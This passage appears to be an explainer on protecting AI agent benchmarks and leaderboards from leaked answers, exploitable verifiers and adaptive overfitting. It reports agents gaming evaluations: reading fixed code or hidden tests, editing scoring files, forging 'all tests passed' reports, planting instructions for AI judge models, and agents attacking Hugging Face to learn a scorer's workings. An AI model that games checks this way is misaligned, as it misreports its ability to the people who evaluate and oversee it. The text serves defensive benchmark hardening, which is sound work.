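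Offline testing also excludes closed models unless their developers hand over the weights. To rank a closed model without its weights, an organiser has to send the test to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep it. A practical compromise is to send each set of tasks once, to every model on the same day, and then retire it.

Tasks that need the internet are harder to protect. Many software tasks only need it to download standard components, so some organisers block every site except those that distribute them. The *SWE MERA Challenge*, a coding contest with new tasks, does this, and so did Jain. But these sites also distribute newer versions of the software that the agent is supposed to fix. CAISI caught o3 installing the latest version of a library and reading the corrected code. Organisers can prevent this by providing a copy of the site from before the fix, or by installing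 everything in advance and allowing no downloads, as Dan and colleagues do where they can.

If a task tests the ability to find things on the web, the organiser can't block web access. According to NIST, Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers, and performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Organisers should at least block known hosts, but copies appear on other sites. Jain describes an agent that found a mirror of SWE-bench with the hidden tests and the official solution. For tasks that require web access, the organiser should write questions whose answers nobody has published in one place, use each question once, and log every page the agent opens.

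## Testing the scoring program before launch

A faulty verifier can give full marks for wrong work even if no answer has leaked. Some verifiers run in the workspace where the agent did the task, so the agent can change the tests or the tools that run them. Some rely on output that the agent can influence, such as a log in which the agent's own code reports that every test passed. Others check for a sign of success that can appear even when the task has failed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an example in CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on servers. One type of attack makes a database pause, but the verifier only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log. Agents could earn the point even if the command never ran, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

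### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed past incidents and grouped the flaws that caused them into eight classes. If a task asks an agent to write a program that sorts a list of names, for example, each of these flaws could let a program that doesn't sort anything get full marks.

| Flaw | How it could affect the sorting task |
|---|---|
| Shared workspace | The verifier runs on the agent's computer and uses a tool that the agent has replaced |
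| Answers supplied with the task | The sorted list is in a folder that the agent can open |
| Running the agent's text as code | The verifier executes something the agent wrote when it should only read it |
| Instructions to a judge model | A comment in the program tells the AI model that grades it to award full marks |
| Loose text matching | The verifier checks that every name appears in the output, but not the order |
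| Gaps in the scoring logic | A malformed answer crashes the verifier, and the benchmark doesn't count the crash as a failure |
| Trusting the agent's report | The verifier looks for "all tests passed" in a file that the agent can write |
| Unneeded permissions | The agent has administrator rights and can use them to reach the verifier's files |

An unneeded permission may be harmless by itself, but it can make another flaw much easier to exploit. Moving the verifier to a separate computer doesn't remove every flaw either. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem-proving task whose verifier rebuilt the agent's project from scratch in its own environment. The agent had turned off the proof check through a setting inside the project. The rebuild kept that setting, so the verifier accepted an invalid proof.

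### BenchJack

Searching for these flaws by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent attacks a benchmark before anyone relies on its scores. The agent first identifies where the scoring happens, which files define the tasks, and where an entrant's work enters the scoring program. It then looks for the eight flaws, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools. Finally, it writes an exploit and repeatedly revises it to score as many points as possible without solving any task. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions that an entrant's agent would have.

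Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark, with near-perfect scores on nine. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one exploit to cover them all. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage, because most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one that affects every task can matter more than a hundred that affect one task each.

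A second coding agent then patched the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues continued with those four: AgentBench, SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) and WebArena (tasks on websites). Within three rounds, patching cut the share of hackable tasks from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

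One round of patching had already worked well on those four benchmarks, so an organiser shouldn't expect the same result on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the patches left most tasks open to new exploits. Wang and colleagues blame designs in which the agent and the verifier share an environment, and conclude that such benchmarks need to be rebuilt. Even a result of zero doesn't rule out exploits that BenchJack missed.

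These findings don't show that ranked entries used the exploits. Wang and colleagues directed their agent to look for flaws, while an entrant's agent is normally trying to do the task. BenchJack could get nearly every point on Terminal-Bench without solving anything, yet Luo and colleagues classed only 5% of the 559 passes they examined on version 2.1 as unearned. Zheng and colleagues found an honest and a dishonest pass on the same task, which was to match related records in a dataset. One agent built a matching program from the supplied data, another downloaded the hidden answers, and both received full marks. A flaw in the task is a reason to check both runs, but reviewers need the record of what each agent did to tell which one cheated.

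Researchers can also plant a flaw and measure how often agents use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two common shortcuts, a hidden solution and readable tests. It can only detect the use of planted shortcuts.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models could not see the verifiers' code but found exploits for 323 tasks (16%). An AI judge separated the exploits from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false positives in the 49 tasks they checked by hand.

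They published the 3,632 successful attacks as a dataset called Terminal Wrench. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) stress that the exploits are specific to individual tasks, which makes them harder to patch than a fault in a shared harness. Their own count was 331 hackable tasks. A later paper with several of the same authors reports the same number of attacks but 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860. These include 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Zhong and colleagues had counted 13. All of the increase from 323 to 409 comes from the Terminal-Bench family, whose versions share tasks, so the papers probably treat duplicates differently. All of these counts are minimums, since the models may have missed exploits.

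To repair such tasks, Zhong and colleagues had AI agents play three roles in a loop:

1. A *solver* attempts the original task honestly, up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers leave the task out.
2. A *hacker* gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. After each failure, it receives a summary of what went wrong. If all three attempts fail, the loop ends.
3. A *fixer* reads the successful attack and the verifier's code, then edits a copy of the verifier to block the attack. It can also rule that the supposed attack was an honest solution.
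4. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit stays. If not, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.
5. The hacker attacks the new version, for up to ten rounds.

In the full version, the hacker can also read the verifier's code, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without it. Fixers working on different tasks share repairs to code the tasks have in common.

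The solver is necessary because a verifier that rejected every answer would stop every attack. Something close to this happened on KernelBench, a benchmark of writing fast code for graphics chips. To save money, Zhong and colleagues tested the fixer's edits there with one fixed reference solution instead of a solver agent. The fixer blocked the exploits, but also the standard method for compiling custom code, which the task instructions showed. The test didn't detect this mistake because the reference solution never used that method. The final verifier stopped every test attack, but also rejected every honest submission from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

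The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let the solution pass. The repaired verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest submissions and 92% of Opus's, and still stopped every test attack.

### Why the loop worked better on KernelBench

On KernelBench, the success rate of known attacks fell from 62% to 0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks in this test, based on 15 strategies published by others. Zero successes in 133 independent attacks would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and the true rate could be higher because attacks based on only 15 strategies were not independent. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of known attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. The rate for attacks that Gemini devised without hints fell further, from 39% to 17%.

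Part of the improvement on Terminal-Bench may just reflect stricter marking. The success rate of known attacks fell by 11 percentage points, but so did the pass rate of honest attempts, from 76% to 65%. On one debugging task, for example, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This blocked faked results but also rejected honest solutions that had changed what the program calculated.

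One reason for the difference is that all 100 KernelBench tasks use the same verifier, so the loop was searching for flaws in one program from 100 starting points. The final verifier contained repairs from fixers working on 13 different tasks. Terminal-Bench tasks each have their own tests and share much less code.

The test attacks on Terminal-Bench were also harder to block from inside the verifier. People devised all eight strategies, and each one hijacked the environment or a tool the verifier depended on. The fixer could edit the tests, but they still ran in a workspace the agent had controlled. Some tasks have no adequate check. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and from inside the container this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

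Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* that the shared workspace was a large part of the problem. Before starting the loop, they moved each verifier to a fresh environment and copied over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. They then had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks against attacks from stronger models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

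| Verifier | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known strategies | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate environment | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 15 rounds of the loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Most of the protection against known strategies came from moving the verifier. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without this step, 82% of those attacks still succeeded. Moving the verifier did almost nothing to stop attackers who could read its code, because they looked for weaknesses in the checks themselves. The loop helped against these attackers, but nearly two in three of their attacks still succeeded.

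Alternating between attacks and repairs worked better than repairing the verifier once after a large batch of attacks. When Opus could read the code, 83.3% of attacks succeeded after a single repair based on up to 15 attacks, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Both methods had the same safeguards for honest solutions. Some flaws became visible only after the fixer had blocked an easier attack.

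Organizers also need to test the scoring program on new honest solutions, because saved ones cover only approaches that somebody has already thought of. In one task, all 11 saved solutions passed after a proposed repair, but a new solver's honest solution then failed because it needed a file that the repair no longer copied to the verifier. When Zeng and colleagues removed all checks on the fixer's edits, the honest pass rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

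### Checking by hand

A checklist takes fewer resources than an automated attack and can reveal different errors. Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 benchmarks. To check *task validity*, a reviewer asks whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. To check *outcome validity*, the reviewer asks whether the verifier reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The rest of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether developers disclose known flaws and the uncertainty in their results.

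Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Revising CVE-Bench with the checklist reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Some checks take very little work, such as running an agent that returns only empty answers. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The verifier counts such a task as solved if nothing has changed, so an empty agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Wang and colleagues also recommend running an empty agent on every task before launch, in their 30-question checklist.

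People using a checklist can also find errors that make scores too low, which BenchJack isn't designed to find. Changes to public websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in one part of OSWorld, lowering one agent's measured success rate there by 28 percentage points.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how a developer can use the checklist when building a benchmark. Pilot runs exposed shortcuts in the original code, so the developers kept the test set away from the agent and had a separate agent calculate the scores. They acknowledge that they still lack a comparison with human researchers.

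### Locking the workspace

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested whether locking parts of the workspace prevents gaming when agents train machine learning models. A scripted attacker could either change the code that calculated the score or read the test data during training. Both attacks always worked when nothing was locked. Locking the scoring code or the test data stopped only the attack on that part, so stopping both attacks required both locks.

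Agents without an attack script edited the scoring code in half the runs and never tried to read the test data. Locking the scoring code increased their median running time by about 25% to 31%. But Atinafu and Cohen used only three tasks and two small, old models, and counted any edit to the scoring file as attempted tampering. Some edits may have been clumsy programming, so the experiment is better evidence about the locks than about how often current agents cheat.

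Even with these locks, a verifier often has to run the agent's code, which can then interfere with the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system that separates running the code from judging the result. It copies the agent's files into a fresh environment, runs them on each test input and sends only the outputs to a trusted grader elsewhere. The grader compares those outputs with the expected answers, which never enter the environment where the agent's code runs. A false report that every test passed therefore earns no credit, except on tests of existing features in many of the converted tasks.

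Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, another software benchmark, for SplitBench at a median cost of about $10 each. When the original verifiers and SplitBench graded the same work, they agreed 98.7% of the time. The original verifiers accepted 230 of 429 attacks that the converting agents had written. SplitBench accepted none, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers admitted a converted task only if it rejected all of its attacks.

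A separate round of attacks was a fairer test. Claude Opus 5.5 could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, and SplitBench rejected 126 of the model's 168 completed attacks (75%). Of the 42 that got through, 33 did so because the original tests were too weak, and none because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. The test for one counting task, for example, accepted a file containing millions of numbers because it only checked that the right number was somewhere in the file. Isolation can't correct a test like that, so organisers also need to attack the tests themselves.

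### Letting competitors break accepted solutions

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, has competitors find weaknesses in its tests. In a standard round, a competitor whose program has passed the preliminary tests can give up the right to change it in order to read rivals' programs for the same problem. The competitor can then submit an input that a rival's program may get wrong. A successful attempt earns 100 points, and a failed one loses 50. Codeforces adds the successful inputs to the final tests, so they can expose the same mistake in other programs.

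This brings in far more reviewers than an organiser could hire, and gives them a reason to look closely at successful entries. It works because Codeforces can settle disputes automatically: a program checks that the input is allowed, and the organisers' own solution supplies the correct output. In an agent contest, a person may have to decide whether an accepted result is wrong. Houlamy and colleagues also point out that a programming contest receives a single program, whereas an agent can hand over a modified environment.

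The method also gives competitors little reason to report a flaw they are using. In the earlier example of 100 equally able entrants and a winner-take-all prize, an exploit that nobody else had was worth 86% of the prize. A reward for reporting it during the contest would have to be worth about as much, unless the competitor feared a penalty. Organizers can pay less by offering the reward before the contest, on practice tasks that use the same verifier, to anyone who shows that a wrong answer can pass. At that stage, anyone who keeps a flaw quiet risks someone else reporting it and collecting the reward.

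### Publishing the verifier or hiding it

Publishing the verifier lets competitors check that it follows the rules and lets outsiders report mistakes. Zhu and colleagues encourage benchmark developers to release both the data and the scoring code for transparency. But publishing the code also helps attackers. On the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attacks when it had the verifier's code and 12.1% when it had neither the code nor hints.

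Publishing the grading code made less difference in SplitBench, which rejected 84% of completed attacks when Opus 5.5 had only a description of the design and 75% when it could read the code. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and models, and safety filters stopped many more of the SplitBench attacks in which Opus lacked the code. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that code is less useful to an attacker when the expected answers are stored elsewhere.

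Organisers should show the scoring code to the people or agents testing it, even if they hide it from competitors. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from the hacker in their loop, the hardened verifiers were weaker against Opus 5, whether or not Opus could read the code. Without code or hints, Opus succeeded 25.8% of the time, about twice its rate after the full loop.

Keeping the scoring program secret may also make it a target. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark attacked the hosting site Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. Publishing the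 scoring rules would have corrected this belief, but it might also have shown the agents an easier way to cheat.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Running a solver before launch can flag such tasks, but a person still has to decide whether an unsolved task is impossible or just hard.

If the organiser can store the expected answers and unreleased test cases away from the agent's code, it is usually better to publish the rest of the verifier. Any random inputs should come from a secret seed, so that reading the code doesn't reveal them. If the answers can't be separated, the organiser should keep the verifier private until entries close and then publish it, so that outsiders can check the result. Someone should also read the code before release. In one SplitBench task, a comment in the grading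 code gave the expected answer, and the attacking agent found it after the AI reviewer had approved the code.

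## Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

A contest's scores can reveal its answers even when the verifier is sound and the answers are well guarded. Suppose a contest asks competitors to label 1,000 pictures as cat or dog, and the organiser returns the exact number of correct labels after every submission. A competitor can submit any list of labels, then change the first label and submit again. The score rises by one if the new label is right and falls by one if the old label was. By repeating this for each picture, the competitor can learn all 1,000 answers in about 1,000 submissions without looking at the pictures.

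### A vote among random guesses

In *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe an attack that makes progress with far fewer submissions. A slightly stronger version, for which Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, gives the code, has three steps:

1. Submit *k* lists of random labels.
2. Swap every label in each list that scored below half, so that the list now scores above half.
3. For each picture, choose the label that most of the lists now give it, and submit the result.

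A random list gets 500 of the 1,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. After the swaps, the lists average about 513. Each is barely better than a coin toss, but their small advantages add up in the vote. The expected public score of the final entry is about

Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*)))

where *n* is the number of labels behind the score and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

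| Random lists submitted | Public score with 1,000 labels | Public score with 10,000 labels | Accuracy on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% | 50% |

The entry has no way to tell cats from dogs, so its accuracy on any other pictures stays at 50%. Its score on a private leaderboard would show this immediately, but until then it would rank above a legitimate entry that gets 75% right.

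Few competitors would do this deliberately, but Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that it resembles ensembling, the common practice of combining several models. Someone who tries 50 variants of a legitimate model and combines those with the best public scores does a mild version of this.

### Fixed and adaptive submissions

The number of submissions matters much less if the competitor has to choose them all before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance, implies that the probability of any of *k* such scores, each computed on *n* labels, being off by more than *ε* is at most 2*k* exp(−2*ε*<sup>2</sup>*n*). With 1,000 labels and 1,000 fixed submissions, every score will be within 7.3 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% probability. For a million fixed submissions, the margin is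 only 9.4 points. The margin grows in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*).

The final entry in the random vote depends on earlier scores, so this bound doesn't apply to it. After 1,000 random lists, its score is 29 points too high, and in general the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*).

Hardt and Recht explain the difference by counting the submissions a competitor might have made. The first submission can get any of *n* + 1 scores, and each score might lead to a different second submission, which can also get any of *n* + 1 scores. After *k* rounds there are up to (*n* + 1)<sup>*k*</sup> possible submissions. The bound has to cover all of them, because the holdout determines which ones the competitor makes. Replacing *k* with (*n* + 1)<sup>*k*</sup> turns log *k* into *k* log(*n* + 1), which is far larger. An organiser can reduce the number of possible submissions by returning fewer scores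 or making each one less informative.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed an algorithm called the Ladder, which returns a new score only when a submission clearly beats the competitor's previous best. The organiser first chooses a step size, say one percentage point. For each submission, the Ladder then does the following:

1. It calculates the submission's score on the holdout.
2. If this is more than one step above the last published score, it rounds the new score to the nearest step and publishes it.
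3. Otherwise, it publishes the old score again.

Here is a short run with a step of one point:

| Submission | Score on the holdout | Score the competitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 72 |
| 4 | 72.8 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.4 | 73 |

The competitor never learns that the second submission was slightly better than the first, so they can't build on a difference that may be pure chance. The drawback is that they also saw no improvement from the fourth submission, though it was 1.2 points better than the third.

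With a step of one point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the competitor makes, so the tree stays small. With a well-chosen step, the published score will very probably stay within an error of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup> of the true score of the best submission so far. This error now depends on the number of submissions, *k*, only through its logarithm.

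The Ladder achieves this by guaranteeing accuracy only for the best submission, whereas an ordinary leaderboard is meant to score every submission accurately. Under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can return accurate scores for many more than *n*<sup>2</sup> adaptively chosen submissions. Even so, by Blum and Hardt's inequality, an organiser who expects 1,000 submissions needs roughly 350,000 labels to be 95% sure that the Ladder's error stays below five points.

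That figure applies to the worst possible attack, and the Ladder did much better against the random vote. In a simulation with 4,000 labels behind the public score, an ordinary leaderboard gave the attacker a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. This version of the Ladder set its step size automatically, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeded one standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

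Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings nearly matched Kaggle's. The sixth and eighth entries swapped places in the private top ten, and the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order in the public top ten, but these entries were too close for the changes to mean much. The contest had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking when there is little overfitting to correct. The evidence that it stops overfitting comes from the simulation.

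### Small holdouts and added noise

Whenever the Ladder publishes a new score, the competitor learns that the latest change helped on this particular holdout. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues exploited this in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), using a simulated medical-style dataset of 120 samples, about a third of which were used for the public leaderboard. Each sample had 1,000 measurements, none with a real connection to the outcome.

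The attacker submits one model per measurement and notes which measurement caused the last jump in the published score. In each later round, the attacker keeps the measurements already chosen and tries adding each of the others. After ten rounds, the public error was about 0.4, but the expected error on the final test was still close to 1, which is roughly the error from always guessing the average outcome.

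Their fix, LadderBoot, repeatedly resamples the holdout at random and publishes the average score across the resamples instead of the exact score. This blurs small improvements, so the attacker can no longer easily tell which measurement helped. A cap on submissions would also have stopped this attack, since ten rounds with 1,000 measurements take nearly 10,000 submissions.

Hardt found another way around the original Ladder. A competitor who already knows some easy answers can get them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few more in each submission while guessing randomly on the others. Every submission beats the last, so the Ladder keeps publishing new scores. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise both when it compares submissions and when it publishes a score. This improves the guaranteed bound on the error from about *n*<sup>−1/3</sup> to about *n*<sup>−0.4</sup>, ignoring logarithmic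 factors.

In Hardt's simulations, adding noise about three times as large as the sampling error of a random list's score mostly neutralised the vote. By the same reasoning as in the formula above, each submission is then a tenth as useful to the attacker, so 1,000 random lists produce a public score of 60% instead of 79%. But with 1,000 labels, noise of that size has a standard deviation of nearly five percentage points, which would scramble the order of most honest entries at the top of the leaderboard. With 100,000 labels, the standard deviation would be about half a point.

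The Shaky Ladder uses ideas from differential privacy, a way of adding noise so that no single example has much influence on the output. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, uses them too. It lets an analyst who has training data check conclusions against the same holdout many times. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the method compares the accuracy on the training data with that on the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask many questions before needing new data.

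### What happened in real contests

Overfitting in practice has been much milder than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If competitors had overfitted to the public data, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

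In the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points either way and centred on zero, as chance would predict. Five contests had larger gaps. One had not split its data randomly between the public and private sets. The other four had little data. One had recordings from only seven people, one had 90 public examples, and two had private sets of 100 and 209 examples.

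Roelofs and colleagues found slightly more overfitting when they looked only at the top 10% of submissions. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of these submissions were about one point too high. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were also most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if feedback caused them. But the effects were small, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions.

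Sculley and colleagues cite this study as evidence that public scores predict how entries rank on the private leaderboard. But Roelofs and colleagues measured gaps in scores rather than changes in rank, because chance alone can reorder entries with nearly equal scores. The private leaderboard can therefore have a different winner from the public one even without adaptive overfitting.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures to collect 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet pictures than on the original test set, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 pictures.

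Severe overfitting does not seem to explain this drop in accuracy. It should have hurt newer models more, because they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old pictures, but newer models lost less. Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet pictures corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 to 1.7 points. The models' ranking also hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet pictures came third on the new ones, with 72.2%, the same rounded score as the new leader.

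Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. When they chose pictures that more human labellers had agreed on, average accuracy rose by 14 points, to slightly above its original level. They could not rule out a kind of overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Why overfitting was mild

One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes. Random lists disagree on half of all labels, so the vote has many different errors to exploit, but good image classifiers mostly misclassify the same pictures. A thousand of them may therefore offer little more variety than a few dozen, and the tree of possible submissions is much smaller than in the worst case.

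Competitors' habits may also help. Hardt and Recht suggest that researchers mostly ignore a result unless it clearly beats the previous best, as if they were using the Ladder. According to work summarised in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), reusing a test set also does less harm when there are many possible labels instead of two.

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are short to describe. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, had proposed estimating overfitting from the length of the instructions an expert would need to reproduce a method, if the expert knew the field but nothing learned from the test. If a few words are enough, the method can't contain much information about the quirks of that particular test.

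Bertran and colleagues replaced the expert with an AI agent. The agent improved models on eight datasets over up to several hundred rounds of feedback. Another agent summarised each improved method in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent had to rebuild each model from only the summary and the training data. The rebuilt model matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases.

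In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each model beat its previous best, which is one bit per submission. On all eight datasets, it did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. This suggests that competitors lose little when organisers report only coarse scores.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Rebuilding from a short summary caught all 38 and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

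### From predictions to agents

Much of this reassurance comes from contests with thousands of test examples, but agent benchmarks are far smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which makes it about the size of the tiny contests they treated as exceptions.

With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and seven improvements, the one-bit method's general guarantee puts the final score within 4.7 points of the true score with 95% confidence. With 89 tasks instead of 5,000 examples, that margin grows to 35 points. Real errors are likely to be much smaller, but a 35-point margin is too wide for an organiser to rely on.

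Tuning studies also suggest that small tests are riskier. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed large collections of experiments in which researchers tried many settings for a model and kept those with the best validation score. Choosing settings this way did no harm in about 60% of runs, but in about 10% the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first ones tried. Schneider and colleagues consider this a concern mainly when data are scarce.

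An agent's score also varies from one run to the next, unlike the score of a fixed file of predictions. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 89 tasks, its overall score has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. A developer who submits it ten times and keeps the best score gains eight points on average. If each submission makes five attempts per task, as most entries to Terminal-Bench do, the gain is still 3.6 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place in February 2026. The Ladder would not prevent this, because a lucky run can beat the previous best score by the required margin without any real improvement.

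Agent tasks are harder to overfit by taking a vote among random submissions. Random guesses get half of all two-way labels right, but a random series of commands almost never repairs a program. Overfitting is easier if the organiser returns a separate result for each task. A total score on 89 tasks has only 90 possible values, while a list of passes and failures has 2<sup>89</sup>. With that list, a developer can add an instruction for each failed task and check whether it worked.

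Submission caps matter more when submitters are automated. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting when agents could see only scores, but they enforced this limit in software and used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples on most tasks. They did not test agents on a benchmark of 89 tasks.

None of these methods deals with exploits. The theory defines the true score as the average that the same scoring rule would give on unlimited fresh examples. An exploit that works on every new task therefore raises the true score, and the Ladder will report that higher score accurately. Coarse feedback doesn't help much either, since a competitor needs only one bit to learn that the exploit works. Rebuilding an entry from a short summary would also fail, because an instruction to delete a certain file fits easily into 32 tokens.

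### Publishing only the best variant

A competitor can also benefit from repeated submissions by choosing which score to make public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by the company LMArena. Visitors type a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site calculates ratings from the votes.

Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many variants privately, publish the one they preferred and withdraw the others. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good, the optimizer's curse alone will make the best measured rating about two standard errors too high. Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real.

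LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. According to The Decoder, LMArena also disputed that testing several variants automatically gives an advantage.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues more convincingly that the bias from choosing a lucky variant "vanishes rapidly" because a released model keeps receiving new votes. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants.

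New votes correct for luck, but how quickly depends on whether the site keeps the old ones. If a variant had 2,000 votes when its developer chose it and the site pools all votes, another 2,000 only halve the bias, and cutting it to a tenth takes 18,000. Discarding the votes from before the choice would remove the bias at once. The threshold of ten is also lenient, since the score of the best of ten equally good variants is already about 1.5 standard errors too high.

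More votes can't correct the ranking of a model that its developer has fitted to the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with questions similar to Arena's. Such a model is better at answering what Arena visitors ask, but may not be better elsewhere.

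Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They mainly recommend publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. These measures would be sensible for any leaderboard.

### Setting the rules for feedback

A *submission cap* should depend on the size of the holdout. To keep the random vote from gaining more than two points, an organiser could allow about 40 submissions with 10,000 two-way labels, but only four with 1,000. Honest competitors overfit far less, so a larger cap is reasonable if a private round decides the prizes. Roelofs and colleagues question whether caps are useful, but Kaggle limited how often teams could submit, so we can't tell from its contests what would happen without a limit. The organiser also needs to verify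 identities, because a cap per account would not have stopped Baidu, which used 30 accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a version of the Ladder with one threshold for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that a team gets no more feedback by opening more accounts.

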